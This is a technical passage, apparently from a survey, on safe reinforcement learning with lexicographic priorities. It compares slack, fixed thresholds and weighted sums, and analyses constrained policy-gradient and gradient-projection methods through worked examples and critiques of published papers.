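Proportional slack is a fraction of the best value, such as 5 per cent. It is convenient when the designer does not know the scale of the rewards, since doubling every safety reward also doubles the slack. But it depends on where the zero of the scale is. In the example, adding the same number to all three safety rewards leaves every comparison between policies unchanged, yet a slack of 5 per cent leads to a different policy each time:

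| Safety rewards of a, b and c | Slack | Best policy | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 4 | 0.5 | b | 6 |
| 100, 99.5, 94 | 5 | b 18 per cent of the time, otherwise c | 9.27 |
| 0, −0.5, −6 | 0 | a | 1 |

A slack set as a percentage of the best return also has the wrong sign when that return is negative. Suppose the fastest possible journey takes 30 minutes and a traveller will accept one up to 20 per cent longer. With a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting, the best return is −30, so the slack is −6. Subtracting it gives a limit of −24, which requires an impossible 24-minute journey. Using the absolute value of the slack gives a limit of −36, which allows the intended 36 minutes.

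Skalse and colleagues include an absolute value in their definition of proportional slack for value-based algorithms, but omit it when they list their experimental settings. They set the slack to 0.1 per cent of the highest action value in CartSafe and 5 per cent in the other two safety tasks. The first objective in all three tasks was to minimize a cost. If the reward was minus the cost, the formula without the absolute value gives a negative tolerance wherever the expected cost is above zero, and the filter would then discard every action. The code presumably used the absolute value.

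Even with the absolute value, proportional slack works poorly for costs. At 5 per cent, a state with an expected future cost of 10 gets a tolerance of 0.5, while a state with an expected cost of 0.01 gets 0.0005. The agent therefore has the most freedom to increase the expected cost in states that are already dangerous. In states that are almost perfectly safe, the tolerance is so small that estimation errors determine which actions remain allowed.

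One alternative is to set the slack as a fraction of a meaningful range, such as the gap in safety between the safest policy and a policy trained only on the task. In the example, this gap is 10 − 4 = 6, and one twelfth of it is 0.5. Shifting the safety rewards doesn't change the gap, and rescaling them changes the gap and the slack by the same factor.

The slack of 0.9k_1 that Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest has a different fault, since it permits a loss of 90 per cent of the recorded value. In their experiments they use a slack of 0.99 times the recorded value, and say they want to stay as close as possible to the original objective. With a recorded value of 0.95, that slack would let the first objective fall to 0.0095. Their aim fits a lower limit of 0.99 times the recorded value, which is a slack of 1 per cent, and they presumably meant the 0.9 as a lower limit too. They also print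 the constraint in their convergence theorem the wrong way round, as K_1* ≥ K_1(θ) − ε, which every policy satisfies when K_1* is the maximum.

The results cannot show which version the code used. The experiments started with β_1 = 2 and β_2 = 1, so the task-reward gradient had at least twice the weight of the robustness gradient, however large the slack was. The policy could therefore keep a high reward even if the constraint never took effect.

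### Slack and noisy estimates

The constraint uses the recorded value k_1, which is an estimate. An error in k_1 changes the slack by the same amount. If k_1 is too high by e, the policy has a slack of only s − e, measured from the true maximum. In the example, with a nominal slack of 0.5 and a true maximum of 10, the results are:

| Recorded value | Actual slack | Safety | Task reward | Correct multiplier |
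|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 6.22 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 0.73 to 10 |
| 10.3 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.8 | None | 10 | 1 | None, grows without limit |

The effect of an error depends on how much task reward each unit of slack adds. Below a slack of 0.5, each unit adds 10 points, so an overestimate of 0.3 lowers task reward by 3 points. An underestimate of the same size raises task reward by only 0.22 points and lowers safety by an extra 0.3.

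Miura and colleagues point out a small version of this effect in their planning algorithm. The algorithm computes the minimum first cost to within an error ε and uses the result to set the limit. If the computed minimum is too low, the final policy can leave up to ε of the slack unused. Planning with a known model can make ε very small, but in reinforcement learning the error comes from sampling and can easily be larger than the slack.

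In the last row of the table, no policy can meet the constraint. The limit is 10.8 − 0.5 = 10.3, but the safest policy reaches only 10. Suppose the algorithm trains on the objectives in turn, the multiplier starts at zero, η is 0.01, and the policy always adapts immediately. The multiplier passes 10 after about 1,200 steps, and the policy then moves to a. Safety is still 0.3 below the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising by 0.003 per step. After another 100,000 steps it is about 310, and the task has almost no influence on the policy. A shrinking learning rate slows this growth but does not stop it, because the learning rates sum to infinity.

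The policy recovers slowly even after the recorded value is corrected. If a new evaluation lowers k_1 to 10, the limit becomes 9.5, and a satisfies it with 0.5 to spare. The multiplier then falls by 0.005 per step, so it takes 60,000 steps to return to 10, and only then does the policy start moving towards b.

An implementation can choose k_1 in a way that usually overestimates it. Suppose the safety return of a varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. An average over 100 runs then has a standard error of 0.5, the same as the slack. If the program records one such average as k_1, and the errors are roughly normal, k_1 will be too high by more than the slack about 16 per cent of the time. If the program records the highest of 20 independent averages, k_1 will be too high by about 0.93 on average, so the constraint will usually be impossible to meet.

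A practical rule is to freeze the policy once J_1 has stopped improving, evaluate it on fresh runs, record the average, and make sure that the slack is at least two standard errors. If σ is now the standard deviation between independent runs, the required number of runs is:

N ≥ (2σ/s)²

With σ = 5 and s = 0.5, this gives 400 runs. The recorded value will then exceed the frozen policy's true safety by more than the slack only about 2 per cent of the time. If 400 runs are too many, the designer has to accept a larger slack and the resulting loss of safety.

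This rule only makes the constraint likely to be attainable. With 400 runs, an overestimate of one standard error removes half of the slack and lowers task reward by 2.5 points. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.05 and the loss falls to half a point. The extra accuracy helps most where a small change in slack has a large effect on task reward. If the multiplier keeps rising during training after safety has levelled off just below its limit, the recorded value may be too high.

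### Experiments with different slacks

Skalse and colleagues tested LDQN on CartSafe, the pole-balancing task, with slacks from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They report that performance changed fairly gradually with the slack. LDQN is their value-based algorithm with a neural network, so the slack was a tolerance per decision.

The worst-case bound allows much larger effects than those seen in CartSafe, but CartSafe is an easy test of slack. Skalse and colleagues note that some policies get a high reward there without ever leaving the safe region, so an agent gains little by using more slack. A task in which every increase in reward required some extra risk would be a harder test.

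The sweep was also coarse compared with the slack in the main comparison, which was 0.1 per cent of the highest action value. If the expected cost was around 10, the limit for two of the constrained baselines, that slack was about 0.01, and the smallest non-zero value in the sweep was twenty times as large. With a slack of zero, the filter would usually leave a single action, because two learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. The reward for balancing the pole would then have almost no influence on the choice.

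The sweep is only indirect evidence about LA2C and LPPO, which limit the loss over the whole return. Skalse and colleagues did not vary the slack when they compared versions of these two algorithms in CartSafe. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the slack as directly controlling the trade-off between robustness and reward, but they ran their gradient method at only one slack setting.

A sweep of slack values on PB-LRL would also need to control the separate weight on safety, β_1, or drop it once the algorithm has fixed k_1. The sweep could then compare the trade-off measured as slack varies with the final multiplier. It would need at least three objectives to detect losses like the one in comfort.

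## Relation to fixed thresholds and weighted sums

A designer who wants an agent to be safe first and useful second can specify this with slack, a fixed threshold or a weighted sum. A fixed threshold turns the problem into a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximizes the task reward while keeping safety at or above the threshold. A weighted sum adds the two rewards with a large weight on safety, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

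In the three-action example, a has a safety reward of 10 and a task reward of 1, b has 9.5 and 6, and c has 4 and 10. A slack of 0.5, a threshold of 9.5 and a safety weight of 5 all lead to the policy that always takes b. They stop agreeing when the rewards change:

| Change to the example | Slack of 0.5 | Threshold of 9.5 | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | b | b | b |
| Every safety reward falls by 2 | b | No policy qualifies | b |
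| Every safety reward rises by 2 | b | b 64 per cent of the time, otherwise c | b |
| Every task reward is ten times as large | b | b | c |

When safety falls by 2, the best attainable value is 8, and slack allows b, at 7.5. This is sensible if the agent has to act anyway, but not if 9.5 was the lowest tolerable safety. When safety rises by 2, the agent can meet the threshold while taking c more than a third of the time, which leaves safety at 9.5 although 12 is attainable. In the last row, the weighted sum is 107.5 for b and 120 for c, so the agent chooses c, with a safety of 4. A fixed weight determines how much gain in the other objective makes up for each unit of safety lost, but it does not limit the total loss.

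### Setting the level in advance

With the original rewards, a threshold of 9 is too loose. It has the same effect as a slack of 1, so the best policy takes action c once in 11 decisions and gains only 0.36 points of task reward. A threshold of 11 is infeasible, because even action a reaches only 10. A designer who has never seen the reward table cannot tell in advance whether a given threshold will be too loose or infeasible.

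Skalse and colleagues' main argument for lexicographic methods is that they need no prior knowledge of how safe a policy can be. Their experiments show how hard it is to choose a threshold. In a driving task, each collision had a cost of 1, and one constrained baseline had to keep the expected cost at or below 1. If a run ends at the first collision, every policy meets that limit, including one that always crashes.

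Slack does not guarantee any absolute level of safety, because its limit depends on which alternatives exist. If a became unavailable, the best attainable safety would be 9.5 and the limit would drop to 9, so the agent would start to take c and lose another half point of safety, even though b is still available. A designer who needs a fixed minimum can combine slack with a fixed threshold by first measuring the best attainable safety and refusing to deploy any policy if that value is below the minimum.

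Shakerinava and colleagues compare all three specifications on a path-planning problem where a short path to the target crosses an unsafe region. Lexicographic optimization produces a path around the region. Penalizing time in the region produces a shorter path through it, although a heavier penalty might have changed that. A constraint produces either path, depending on the threshold, and matches the lexicographic path when the threshold is zero. A threshold of zero is feasible only because a completely safe path exists.

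Sometimes the choice between a fixed threshold and slack depends on which quantity the designer can specify. Miura and colleagues adapted a search-and-rescue problem that originally minimized rescue time while limiting fuel to half of what the fastest plan would use. Their version uses slack and ranks rescue time first and fuel second. The original suits a vehicle with a fixed tank, while the version with slack suits a rescue service that can say how many minutes of delay it would accept to save fuel.

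### From slack to thresholds

If the best values are known, slack translates directly into thresholds. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, solve a problem with slack as a series of constrained MDPs. In terms of rewards, their construction has these steps:

1. Maximize J_1 without constraints. Call the result M_1 and set the first threshold to M_1 − ε_1.
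2. Maximize J_2 subject to the first threshold. Call the result M_2 and set the second threshold to M_2 − ε_2.
3. Continue down the list, adding one threshold each time, and return the last policy.

Li and Sun describe the same series without slack, though they write "minimize" where the problem needs "maximize". They object that every step searches the whole policy space again.

Each of these constrained problems has a feasible solution. The policy that solved the previous step meets every earlier threshold, and it meets the new one because that threshold is no higher than the value the policy just reached. Miura and colleagues use this argument to prove that, under mild conditions, shortest-path problems with slack have an optimal policy, and they count this as an advantage over constrained problems. The argument fails if sampling error inflates a recorded value by more than the slack.

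Pineda and colleagues solve each constrained MDP as a linear program whose unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. One equation per state balances arrivals and departures, and each threshold adds one inequality. The solution is exact, but the designer has to know all the transition probabilities, and the program covers every state, including those a good policy never visits. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 positions with four moves has four million unknowns. Miura and colleagues keep the construction but replace the full linear program with a heuristic search that expands the state space only where it looks useful. With either method, the resulting policy may have to choose some actions at random.

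PB-LRL follows the same series but uses sampled estimates instead of exact values. It replaces M_j with its recorded value k_j, and the linear program with gradient steps. It therefore needs no model or list of all the states, but it loses the guarantee that each step of the series finds the true optimum.

### From thresholds to slack

Converting a fixed threshold into a slack also requires knowing the best achievable values. If the best achievable safety value is M_1 = 10, a safety threshold of 9 corresponds to a slack of 10 − 9 = 1. A threshold of 11 would give a slack of −1, so no policy can meet that threshold.

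With several thresholds c_1, c_2 and so on, the designer solves a sequence of lexicographic problems. The first gives M_1 and the slack ε_1 = M_1 − c_1. The second uses this slack to find M_2, which gives ε_2 = M_2 − c_2, and later steps follow the same pattern. After step i, the remaining policies are exactly those that meet the first i thresholds, so the last problem has the same solutions as the constrained MDP. The order of the thresholds makes no difference if they can all be met together. This is a wasteful way to solve the problem, because a constrained solver does not need the M_i.

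*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) treats lexicographic problems and constrained MDPs as special cases of one model. The objectives form a graph, and each link has a slack that limits how much one objective may fall to improve the next. The graph is a chain for a lexicographic problem and a fan for a constrained MDP, where every constraint links directly to the final objective.

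The same slacks can produce different limits in a chain and in a fan. Suppose comfort is a third objective, and safety and the task each have a slack of 0.5. In a chain, safety must be at least 9.5. The best task reward possible under that limit is 6, so the task limit is 5.5. In a fan, each slack is measured from the objective's own unconstrained best, so both limits are 9.5, and no policy meets both. The limits are therefore guaranteed to be feasible only when each best value is computed under the higher-priority limits.

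Clipping also turns a threshold into a lexicographic problem, and it doesn't require knowing M_1. The first objective becomes the smaller of J_1 and the threshold, and J_2 breaks ties. With a threshold of 9, all policies with a safety of at least 9 tie, so the one with the highest task reward is optimal. If no policy reaches the threshold, as with a threshold of 11, clipping changes nothing and the safest policy, a, is optimal.

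The clipping has to apply to the expected total. Clipping each reward at 9 instead would give a and b a safety reward of 9 and c one of 4. Strict priority would then always select b, whereas the constrained MDP allows c once in 11 decisions.

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use clipping with value-based learning. They train one network for the main cost and one for each constraint cost. At every step, the controller checks the constraints in order of priority and keeps the actions whose predicted cost is within each limit. If some actions meet all the limits, it takes the one with the lowest main cost. If none meets the next limit, it takes the remaining action that comes closest. The designer can change the thresholds without training again, which a weighted sum does not allow.

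Giuseppi and Pietrabissa point out that their approach is conservative because it applies the limits from every state, whereas a constrained MDP applies them only on average over the starting states. But training a separate network for each cost can also make the approach too permissive. A network that learns to minimize one cost predicts the future cost if the agent keeps minimizing it. Suppose a run has ten choices between a and b, where b costs 0.5 in safety and a costs nothing, and the limit on the total is 0.5. At each choice, the network predicts a total of 0.5 for taking b now and a from then on, so the controller accepts b all ten times and the total is 5. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's optimality result assumes exact values, but these must be the values of the policy that the controller actually follows.

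### When a weight is large enough

With a weight w on safety, actions a, b and c score 10w + 1, 9.5w + 6 and 4w + 10. Action a beats c when w is above 1.5. It ties with b when w is 10 and beats b when w is higher, so any weight above 10 gives the same choice as strict priority.

Such a weight exists in every problem with finitely many states and actions, provided that the objectives share a discount factor. The weighted sum is then an ordinary reward, so at least one of its best policies is deterministic, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Let π* be a deterministic lexicographic optimum, and let π be any deterministic policy that is less safe. Then π* has the higher weighted sum if:

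w > [J_2(π) − J_2(π*)] / [J_1(π*) − J_1(π)]

The denominator is positive, so the right-hand side is finite for every π. A weight above the largest of these ratios ranks π* above every less safe policy, and equally safe policies are ranked by task reward. A randomized policy cannot score higher than π*, because its objectives are an average of those of deterministic policies. The argument fails for continuous actions, because the ratios may have no upper limit. In the earlier example where the agent chooses a speed, no finite weight makes it stand still.

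The largest ratio is also the rate at which the lower-priority return increases with slack at zero slack, so finding the right weight requires solving the lexicographic problem that the weight was supposed to replace. Guessing the weight is risky because the ratio can be extremely large. Suppose an unsafe outcome carries a penalty of 1, and a shortcut earns 1 point but adds a probability p of that outcome. The weight then has to exceed 1/p, which is 10 when p is 0.1 and a million when p is one in a million. The right weight therefore depends on the environment, although Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

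A very large weight on safety makes differences in task reward hard to detect. Suppose action d is exactly as safe as a but has a task reward of 5 instead of 1, and measured safety varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. With a weight of 1,000, the safety noise in the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 5,000, while the expected sums for a and d differ by only 4. Reducing the standard error of an average return to 2 takes about 6.25 million runs, compared with about 760 for a weight of 11. PB-LRL has a similar problem because the ratio of β_1 to β_2 grows throughout training.

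In practice, designers adjust weights by trial and error. Wray and colleagues consider this too much work for many problems, because many compromises are defensible and the alternatives are hard to visualize. Weights also cannot reproduce the effect of every slack. For example, a slack of 0.3 requires a specific mixture of a and b, and no weight makes that mixture the only optimum.

### Why no number ranks all the policies

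A weight of 11 finds the right policy in the example but ranks some of the others in the wrong order. A policy that chooses *a* 92 per cent of the time and *c* otherwise has a safety of 9.52 and a task reward of 1.72. Strict priority ranks this mixture above *b*, which has a safety of 9.5, but the weighted sum ranks *b* higher, at 110.5 compared with 106.44 for the mixture.

Ranking this pair correctly takes a weight above 214. A mixture with a safety of 9.501 would need a weight above 4,000, and the required weight grows without bound as the mixture's safety gets closer to 9.5. So no finite weight ranks every random policy correctly, although a large enough one correctly ranks all the deterministic policies.

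More complicated formulas cannot reduce the ranking to a single number either. At each safety level between 4 and 10, policies can have a range of task rewards. At 9.5, for example, they run from 1.75 to 6. If a formula gave each policy a number that matched the ranking, the numbers at each safety level would span an interval, and the intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that is in no other interval. This is impossible because there are more safety levels between 4 and 10 than there are fractions.

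The full ranking matters because training rarely ends at the exact optimum. A weight that is only guaranteed to give the best policy the highest score may still rank two suboptimal policies in the wrong order.

### Policies that work from every starting state

Shakerinava and colleagues derive lexicographic rewards from assumptions about preferences. They keep three of the usual axioms of expected utility, completeness, transitivity and independence, and drop continuity. They add memorylessness, which means that past events do not change how an agent ranks possible futures, unless an event ends the process. They prove that such preferences always correspond to a vector of utilities u, compared in lexicographic order, with:

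u(event e, then future τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards, and the matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. Γ(e) is zero if e ends the process. Otherwise its diagonal entries are positive and all entries above the diagonal are zero, so higher-priority utilities can affect lower-priority ones but not the reverse. PB-LRL uses one constant discount factor per objective, which is the special case where Γ is a constant diagonal matrix.

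Two rewards are enough if a single unsafe outcome is worse than anything else at any probability, and preferences among safe outcomes satisfy continuity. The first utility is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second as the expected utility given safety. Their formula multiplies this by the probability of safety, but the ranking is the same because the second utility only matters when the probabilities of safety are equal.

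Their main result about policies covers strict priority with finitely many states and actions and diagonal entries below 1. These problems have a deterministic policy that is stationary (its choice depends only on the current state) and uniformly optimal (it is best from every starting state). Ordinary MDPs have the same property, but constrained MDPs may lack it, because their optimal policies may have to randomize and the best stationary policy can depend on where a run starts.

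Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the independence axiom, which constrained MDPs violate. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one option to another keeps that preference when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. With a safety threshold of 9.5, a is preferable to c because c violates the constraint. If each is then mixed with a, so that the original option comes up one time in twelve, the first mixture is just a, with a task reward of 1. The mixture of c and a has a safety of exactly 9.5 and a task reward of 1.75, so it is now preferable to a.

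Slack reintroduces this problem, since a slack of 0.5 sets the same limit of 9.5. Slack can also make the best policy depend on the starting state. Suppose a run consists of choosing between a and b at X, then again at Y. The rewards are the usual ones, except that b has a task reward of 8 at X. There is no discounting, and the slack on total safety is 0.5.

The slack lets a run that starts at X take b once. The run gains more from b at X, so it takes a at Y. A run that starts at Y can take b there. If half of the runs start in each state and the slack applies to their average safety, the best policy always takes b at X and takes it half of the time at Y. The best policy therefore takes b at Y never, always or half of the time, depending only on where runs start. Under strict priority, taking a in both states is optimal in all three cases.

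A PB-LRL policy trained with a fixed slack is therefore tuned to the starting states it saw in training. If the agent later starts elsewhere, the policy may exceed the slack or leave it unused. A tolerance for each decision avoids this because the allowed actions depend only on the current state, but the total loss can exceed that tolerance.

### Constrained policy gradient methods

After PB-LRL has fixed k_1, its second subproblem is a constrained MDP with a threshold of k_1 − τ. Other policy gradient methods for constrained MDPs could solve it too. Three well-known ones differ from PB-LRL mainly in what the designer supplies and in what their theory covers:

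| Method | Designer supplies | Theoretical result | Safety during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PB-LRL | Order of objectives and slack | Convergence to a lexicographic optimum | Not promised |
| RCPO | Thresholds | Convergence to a policy that meets them | Not promised |
| CPO | Thresholds | Limit on the violation after each update | Approximate |
| CRPO | Thresholds | Shrinking error and violation, averaged over updates | Not promised for each policy |

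Tessler and co-authors introduced reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) in 2019. RCPO subtracts λ times a penalty from each reward and trains the actor and a single critic on the result. The multiplier λ changes more slowly than the actor and critic, and rises while the expected penalty is above its threshold. This is similar to PB-LRL's second subproblem, except that PB-LRL has a critic for each reward and measures its limit instead of using a fixed threshold. The convergence proof for RCPO assumes that every local minimum of the expected penalty meets the threshold. This assumption rules out infeasible thresholds, such as a safety of 11 in the example, and poor local optima, which are harder to check for.

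Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and co-authors published in 2017, aims to meet the constraints after every update. Each step maximizes an estimate of the reward improvement, subject to an estimate of the constraint and a limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. If the current policy violates the constraint too badly for any such step to repair it, CPO takes a step that only reduces the cost. After an exact solution of the step problem, the expected cost exceeds its threshold by at most:

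√(2δ) γe / (1 − γ)²

Here e is the largest change in expected cost advantage that the new policy causes in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, the bound is 140. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing for these values. CPO's protection during training therefore depends mostly on how accurate its local estimates are.

Xu, Liang and Lan introduced constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) in 2021, which uses no multipliers. If every estimated constraint is within a small tolerance of its threshold, CRPO takes a step to improve the reward. Otherwise it picks a violated constraint and takes a step to reduce the violation. It can therefore respond to a violation immediately, whereas a multiplier has to build up first.

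For policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, both the loss of reward and the constraint violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, apart from errors in the estimated values. However, CRPO returns a policy chosen at random from those at which it took a reward step, and this guarantee holds on average over that choice. CRPO may also repair violated constraints in any order, so a lexicographic version would have to start with the most important violated constraint.

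Setting an infeasible threshold does not make CPO or CRPO lexicographic. With a safety threshold of 11, both would keep taking steps to improve safety and would never optimize the task reward. Strict priority selects d over a because d is exactly as safe and has a task reward four points higher, whereas CPO and CRPO would not favor either one.

Skalse and colleagues promise only that the final policy is safe, and they contrast this with CPO and other methods that emphasize safety during learning. A designer could combine the two approaches by training on safety alone, recording k_1, and then using CPO for the task with a threshold of k_1 − τ. The second stage would begin with a policy that meets its constraint, and CPO would try to keep the policy within it. The agent could still act unsafely in the first stage, because it would still be learning which actions are safe.

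## Projecting gradients instead of adjusting multipliers

In PB-LRL, the multiplier on safety rises only after safety has fallen below its limit. Gradient projection instead alters the task gradient before the policy changes, so that a very small step along the altered gradient would not lower safety.

### Projection onto a half-space

Let g_1 be the gradient of safety and g_2 the gradient of the task reward. A step of size α in the direction d changes safety by about α g_1·d, where the dot product g_1·d is negative if the two directions conflict. The directions with g_1·d ≥ 0 form a half-space, bounded by the plane at right angles to g_1. If g_2 lies in this half-space, the method uses it unchanged. Otherwise it uses the closest direction that does. The shortest way from g_2 to the plane runs parallel to g_1, so d = g_2 + μg_1 for some number μ, and setting g_1·d to zero gives:

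d = g_2 + μg_1, where μ = −(g_1·g_2) / ‖g_1‖²

In the three-action example, with all three actions equally likely, g_1·g_2 is −2.91 and ‖g_1‖² is 2.46, so μ is 1.18:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gradient g_1 | 0.72 | 0.56 | −1.28 |
| Task gradient g_2 | −1.56 | 0.11 | 1.44 |
| Projected task gradient d | −0.70 | 0.77 | −0.06 |

The original task gradient mainly shifts probability from a to c. The projected gradient shifts it from a to b and leaves safety unchanged to first order. The task reward still rises, but at a rate of 1.09 per unit of step size instead of 4.52.

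Like a Lagrange multiplier, μ is a weight on the safety gradient, but the method recomputes it from the current gradients at every step. When the policy mixes only a and b, μ is exactly 10, the task gain per unit of slack over that range. The two gradients then point in opposite directions and d is zero, because any gain on the task would reduce safety.

Projection preserves the current level of safety, however poor it is. Starting from equal probabilities and taking very small projected steps, the policy would approach one that takes b about 70 per cent of the time and c otherwise. Its task reward would be 7.21, but its safety would still be 7.83, below the attainable 10. A lexicographic method therefore also needs steps that improve safety.

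### Why finite steps lose safety

The test g_1·d ≥ 0 ignores curvature. If safety is a strictly concave function of the parameters, every finite step in a direction with g_1·d = 0 lowers safety. Expected reward under a softmax policy curves upwards in some places and downwards in others, so a projected step can raise or lower safety. From equal probabilities, a projected step of size 1 raises safety to 8.13. If the policy instead takes action a 90 per cent of the time and b and c 5 per cent each, safety starts at 9.675, and a projected step of size 1 lowers it by 0.0004, while a step of size 10 lowers it by 0.07. For small steps, the loss grows with the square of the step size, so covering the same distance in steps half as long loses about half as much safety.

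Projection protects safety least where safety is at its maximum. In the earlier example, the agent chooses a speed x, safety is 10 − x² and the task reward is x. At x = 0 the safety gradient is zero, so every direction passes the test. A step of size 0.1 takes the speed to 0.1 and safety to 9.99. The gradients now conflict, so projection blocks any further increase in speed, but nothing brings the speed back to zero.

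### The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, by Tercan and Prabhu, replaces the half-space with a narrower cone. Given the user's thresholds, the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) finds each update as follows:

1. Estimate the value and gradient of every objective.
2. Select the most important objective that is below its threshold, or the last objective if all the thresholds are met.
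3. Project the gradient of the selected objective onto a cone around the gradient of each more important objective, in order of priority.
4. Check that the result lies in all these cones and also makes a small enough angle with the selected objective's own gradient. If so, take a step in that direction. Otherwise, return no direction.

The cone around g_1 contains all directions within 90° − Δ of it. With Δ = 0 it is the half-space, and a larger Δ makes the algorithm more cautious. If φ is the angle between g_1 and g_2, and g_2 lies outside the cone, the projection is:

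d = (cos Δ / sin φ) sin(Δ + φ) [g_2 + g_1 (‖g_2‖/‖g_1‖)(sin φ tan Δ − cos φ)]

In the example, φ is about 151°. With Δ = 10°, the projected direction is (−0.41, 0.55, −0.14). Safety now rises at a rate of 0.19, which leaves room for some loss through curvature, but the task reward rises at only 0.50, less than half the rate for the half-space. Once Δ exceeds about 14.7°, no direction is close enough to both gradients, and the algorithm returns none. (The printed check demands an angle strictly smaller than 90° − Δ, which rejects even a successful projection, because that lies exactly on the cone's surface. An implementation needs a small tolerance.)

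Tercan and Prabhu describe an earlier method, published by Uchibe and Doya in 2008, that also projects onto half-spaces and adds a correction for violated constraints. If no valid direction exists, that method ignores the most violated constraints first, which is unacceptable when they include the most important objective. Tercan and Prabhu also worry that a half-space lets the first objective fall back below its threshold, so the algorithm keeps switching between objectives.

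Cones also limit task performance, because safety usually keeps rising above its threshold while the algorithm optimizes the task. In the example, with a threshold of 9.5, a policy whose safety has reached 9.6 can score at most 5 on the task instead of 6. LPA's optional active constraints heuristic addresses this by projecting against an objective only when its value is below its threshold or within a buffer of it.

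Tercan and Prabhu tested this rule on two functions of two variables, with Δ = 2° and a threshold of −0.5 for the first. Without the rule, the functions ended at −0.450 and −0.580. With it, they ended at −0.496 and −0.554, but the path zigzagged as the algorithm repeatedly gave up too much of the first objective and corrected itself. With the functions as printed, the second could reach −0.44, which would make both results poor. The printed first function probably has the wrong sign on its xy term. With that sign reversed, the best possible value for the second function is about −0.55, which fits the reported results.

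### What the convergence proposition covers

Proposition 5.1 concerns single steps. If every objective is concave with limited curvature and the steps are small enough, no step lowers an objective more important than the selected one. The selected objective rises, unless it is already at its maximum or no direction is close enough to all the relevant gradients. For two objectives, the proof requires a step size of at most:

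2 sin Δ ‖g_1‖ / (L sin(Δ + φ) ‖g_2‖)

where L bounds the curvature. With the example's gradients, this is 0.77/L for Δ = 10°, 0.11/L for Δ = 2° and zero for a half-space. It also shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the best safety value, where ‖g_1‖ vanishes.

The proof also shows that LPA takes at most D²/(2αs) steps on the first objective before it starts optimizing the second. Here D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, α is the step size, and s is the slack implied by the threshold, which is the gap between the threshold and the best value. Halving the slack doubles the bound, and with no slack the algorithm may never start optimizing the second objective.

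For three or more objectives, the proof assumes that the projected direction lies in every cone whenever a suitable direction exists, but one pass of projections does not guarantee this. Suppose the gradients, from most to least important, are (0, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (−1, −1, 1), and Δ is zero. Projecting the third against the first gives (−1, 0, 1), and projecting that against the second gives (−0.5, −0.5, 1), which conflicts with the first again. LPA then returns no direction, although (0, 0, 1) would improve the third objective without harming the others to first order. The same happens for small positive Δ.

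The larger limitation is that the proposition assumes concave objectives, and expected reward is generally not concave in the parameters of a neural network. Even for concave objectives, the proposition guarantees steady progress but not that the final point is a lexicographic optimum.

### Experiments with REINFORCE

Tercan and Prabhu combined LPA with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that weights each action by the return that followed it and uses no critic. They tested it on problems that are hard for thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ), the value-based approach that goes back to Gábor and colleagues. In one maze, the first objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid bad tiles. Only the goal gives a reward for the first objective, so discounting keeps every action's value below the threshold until the last move, and TLQ ignores the bad tiles.

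In 4 of 10 training runs on this kind of problem, LPA found a policy that succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 runs reached the same standard. The method can therefore solve such problems, but not reliably. The test with the goal first was also a fairly weak test of the priorities, because the agent could reach the goal without stepping on any bad tile.

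The evidence for cones comes from a test on a tree with five levels of left-or-right choices, where each leaf holds a fruit with six nutrient values. The agent had to find the fruit that matched the ordered preferences. In results averaged over three runs, LPA found this fruit when Δ was suitable, while half-space projection and TLQ did not. Performance was sensitive to Δ, so using a cone adds a setting that has to be tuned.

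The REINFORCE version uses the return of a single episode to check whether an objective has met its threshold. If the true safety is 10, the threshold is 9.5 and returns are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5, about 46 per cent of episodes fall below the threshold. LPA would then use nearly half its updates on an objective that already meets its threshold. Averaging returns over many episodes would reduce this problem.

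### LPPG-RL

The LPPG-RL method of Qiu and colleagues goes back to half-spaces but solves the projection exactly. For objective N, it looks for the direction d closest to g_N that satisfies:

g_i·d ≥ −ε_i for every i ≤ N

Here ε_i is a tolerance, set to zero in all the experiments. Every half-space contains the zero vector, so the problem always has a solution, though that solution may be zero.

Their solver, Dykstra's projection algorithm, projects onto the half-spaces repeatedly. It stores the correction made for each half-space and adds it back before projecting onto that half-space again, which leads it to the closest point and not just to some point that meets the conditions. In the three-gradient example, the remaining conflict with the first objective is 0.5 after one pass, 0.25 after two and about 10⁻⁶ after twenty, and the direction approaches (0, 0, 1). (The update printed in the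 main text projects even when a condition already holds. The pseudocode in the appendix has the correct form.)

Qiu and colleagues timed the search for a direction in a navigation task with up to 100 goals. All the solvers found the same direction to within a relative error of 10⁻⁶, and the fastest general-purpose solver in most settings was OSQP:

| Goals | Dykstra | OSQP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 ms | 18.3 ms |
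| 10 | 5.3 ms | 41.5 ms |
| 20 | 22 ms | 87 ms |
| 50 | 686 ms | 702 ms |
| 100 | 2,983 ms | 2,908 ms |

The difference matters because training requires many projections. With the paper's settings, a million steps of experience produce about 156,000 small policy updates. If each update requires one projection, the projections for the one-goal task take about two and a half minutes in total with Dykstra's algorithm and 48 minutes with OSQP.

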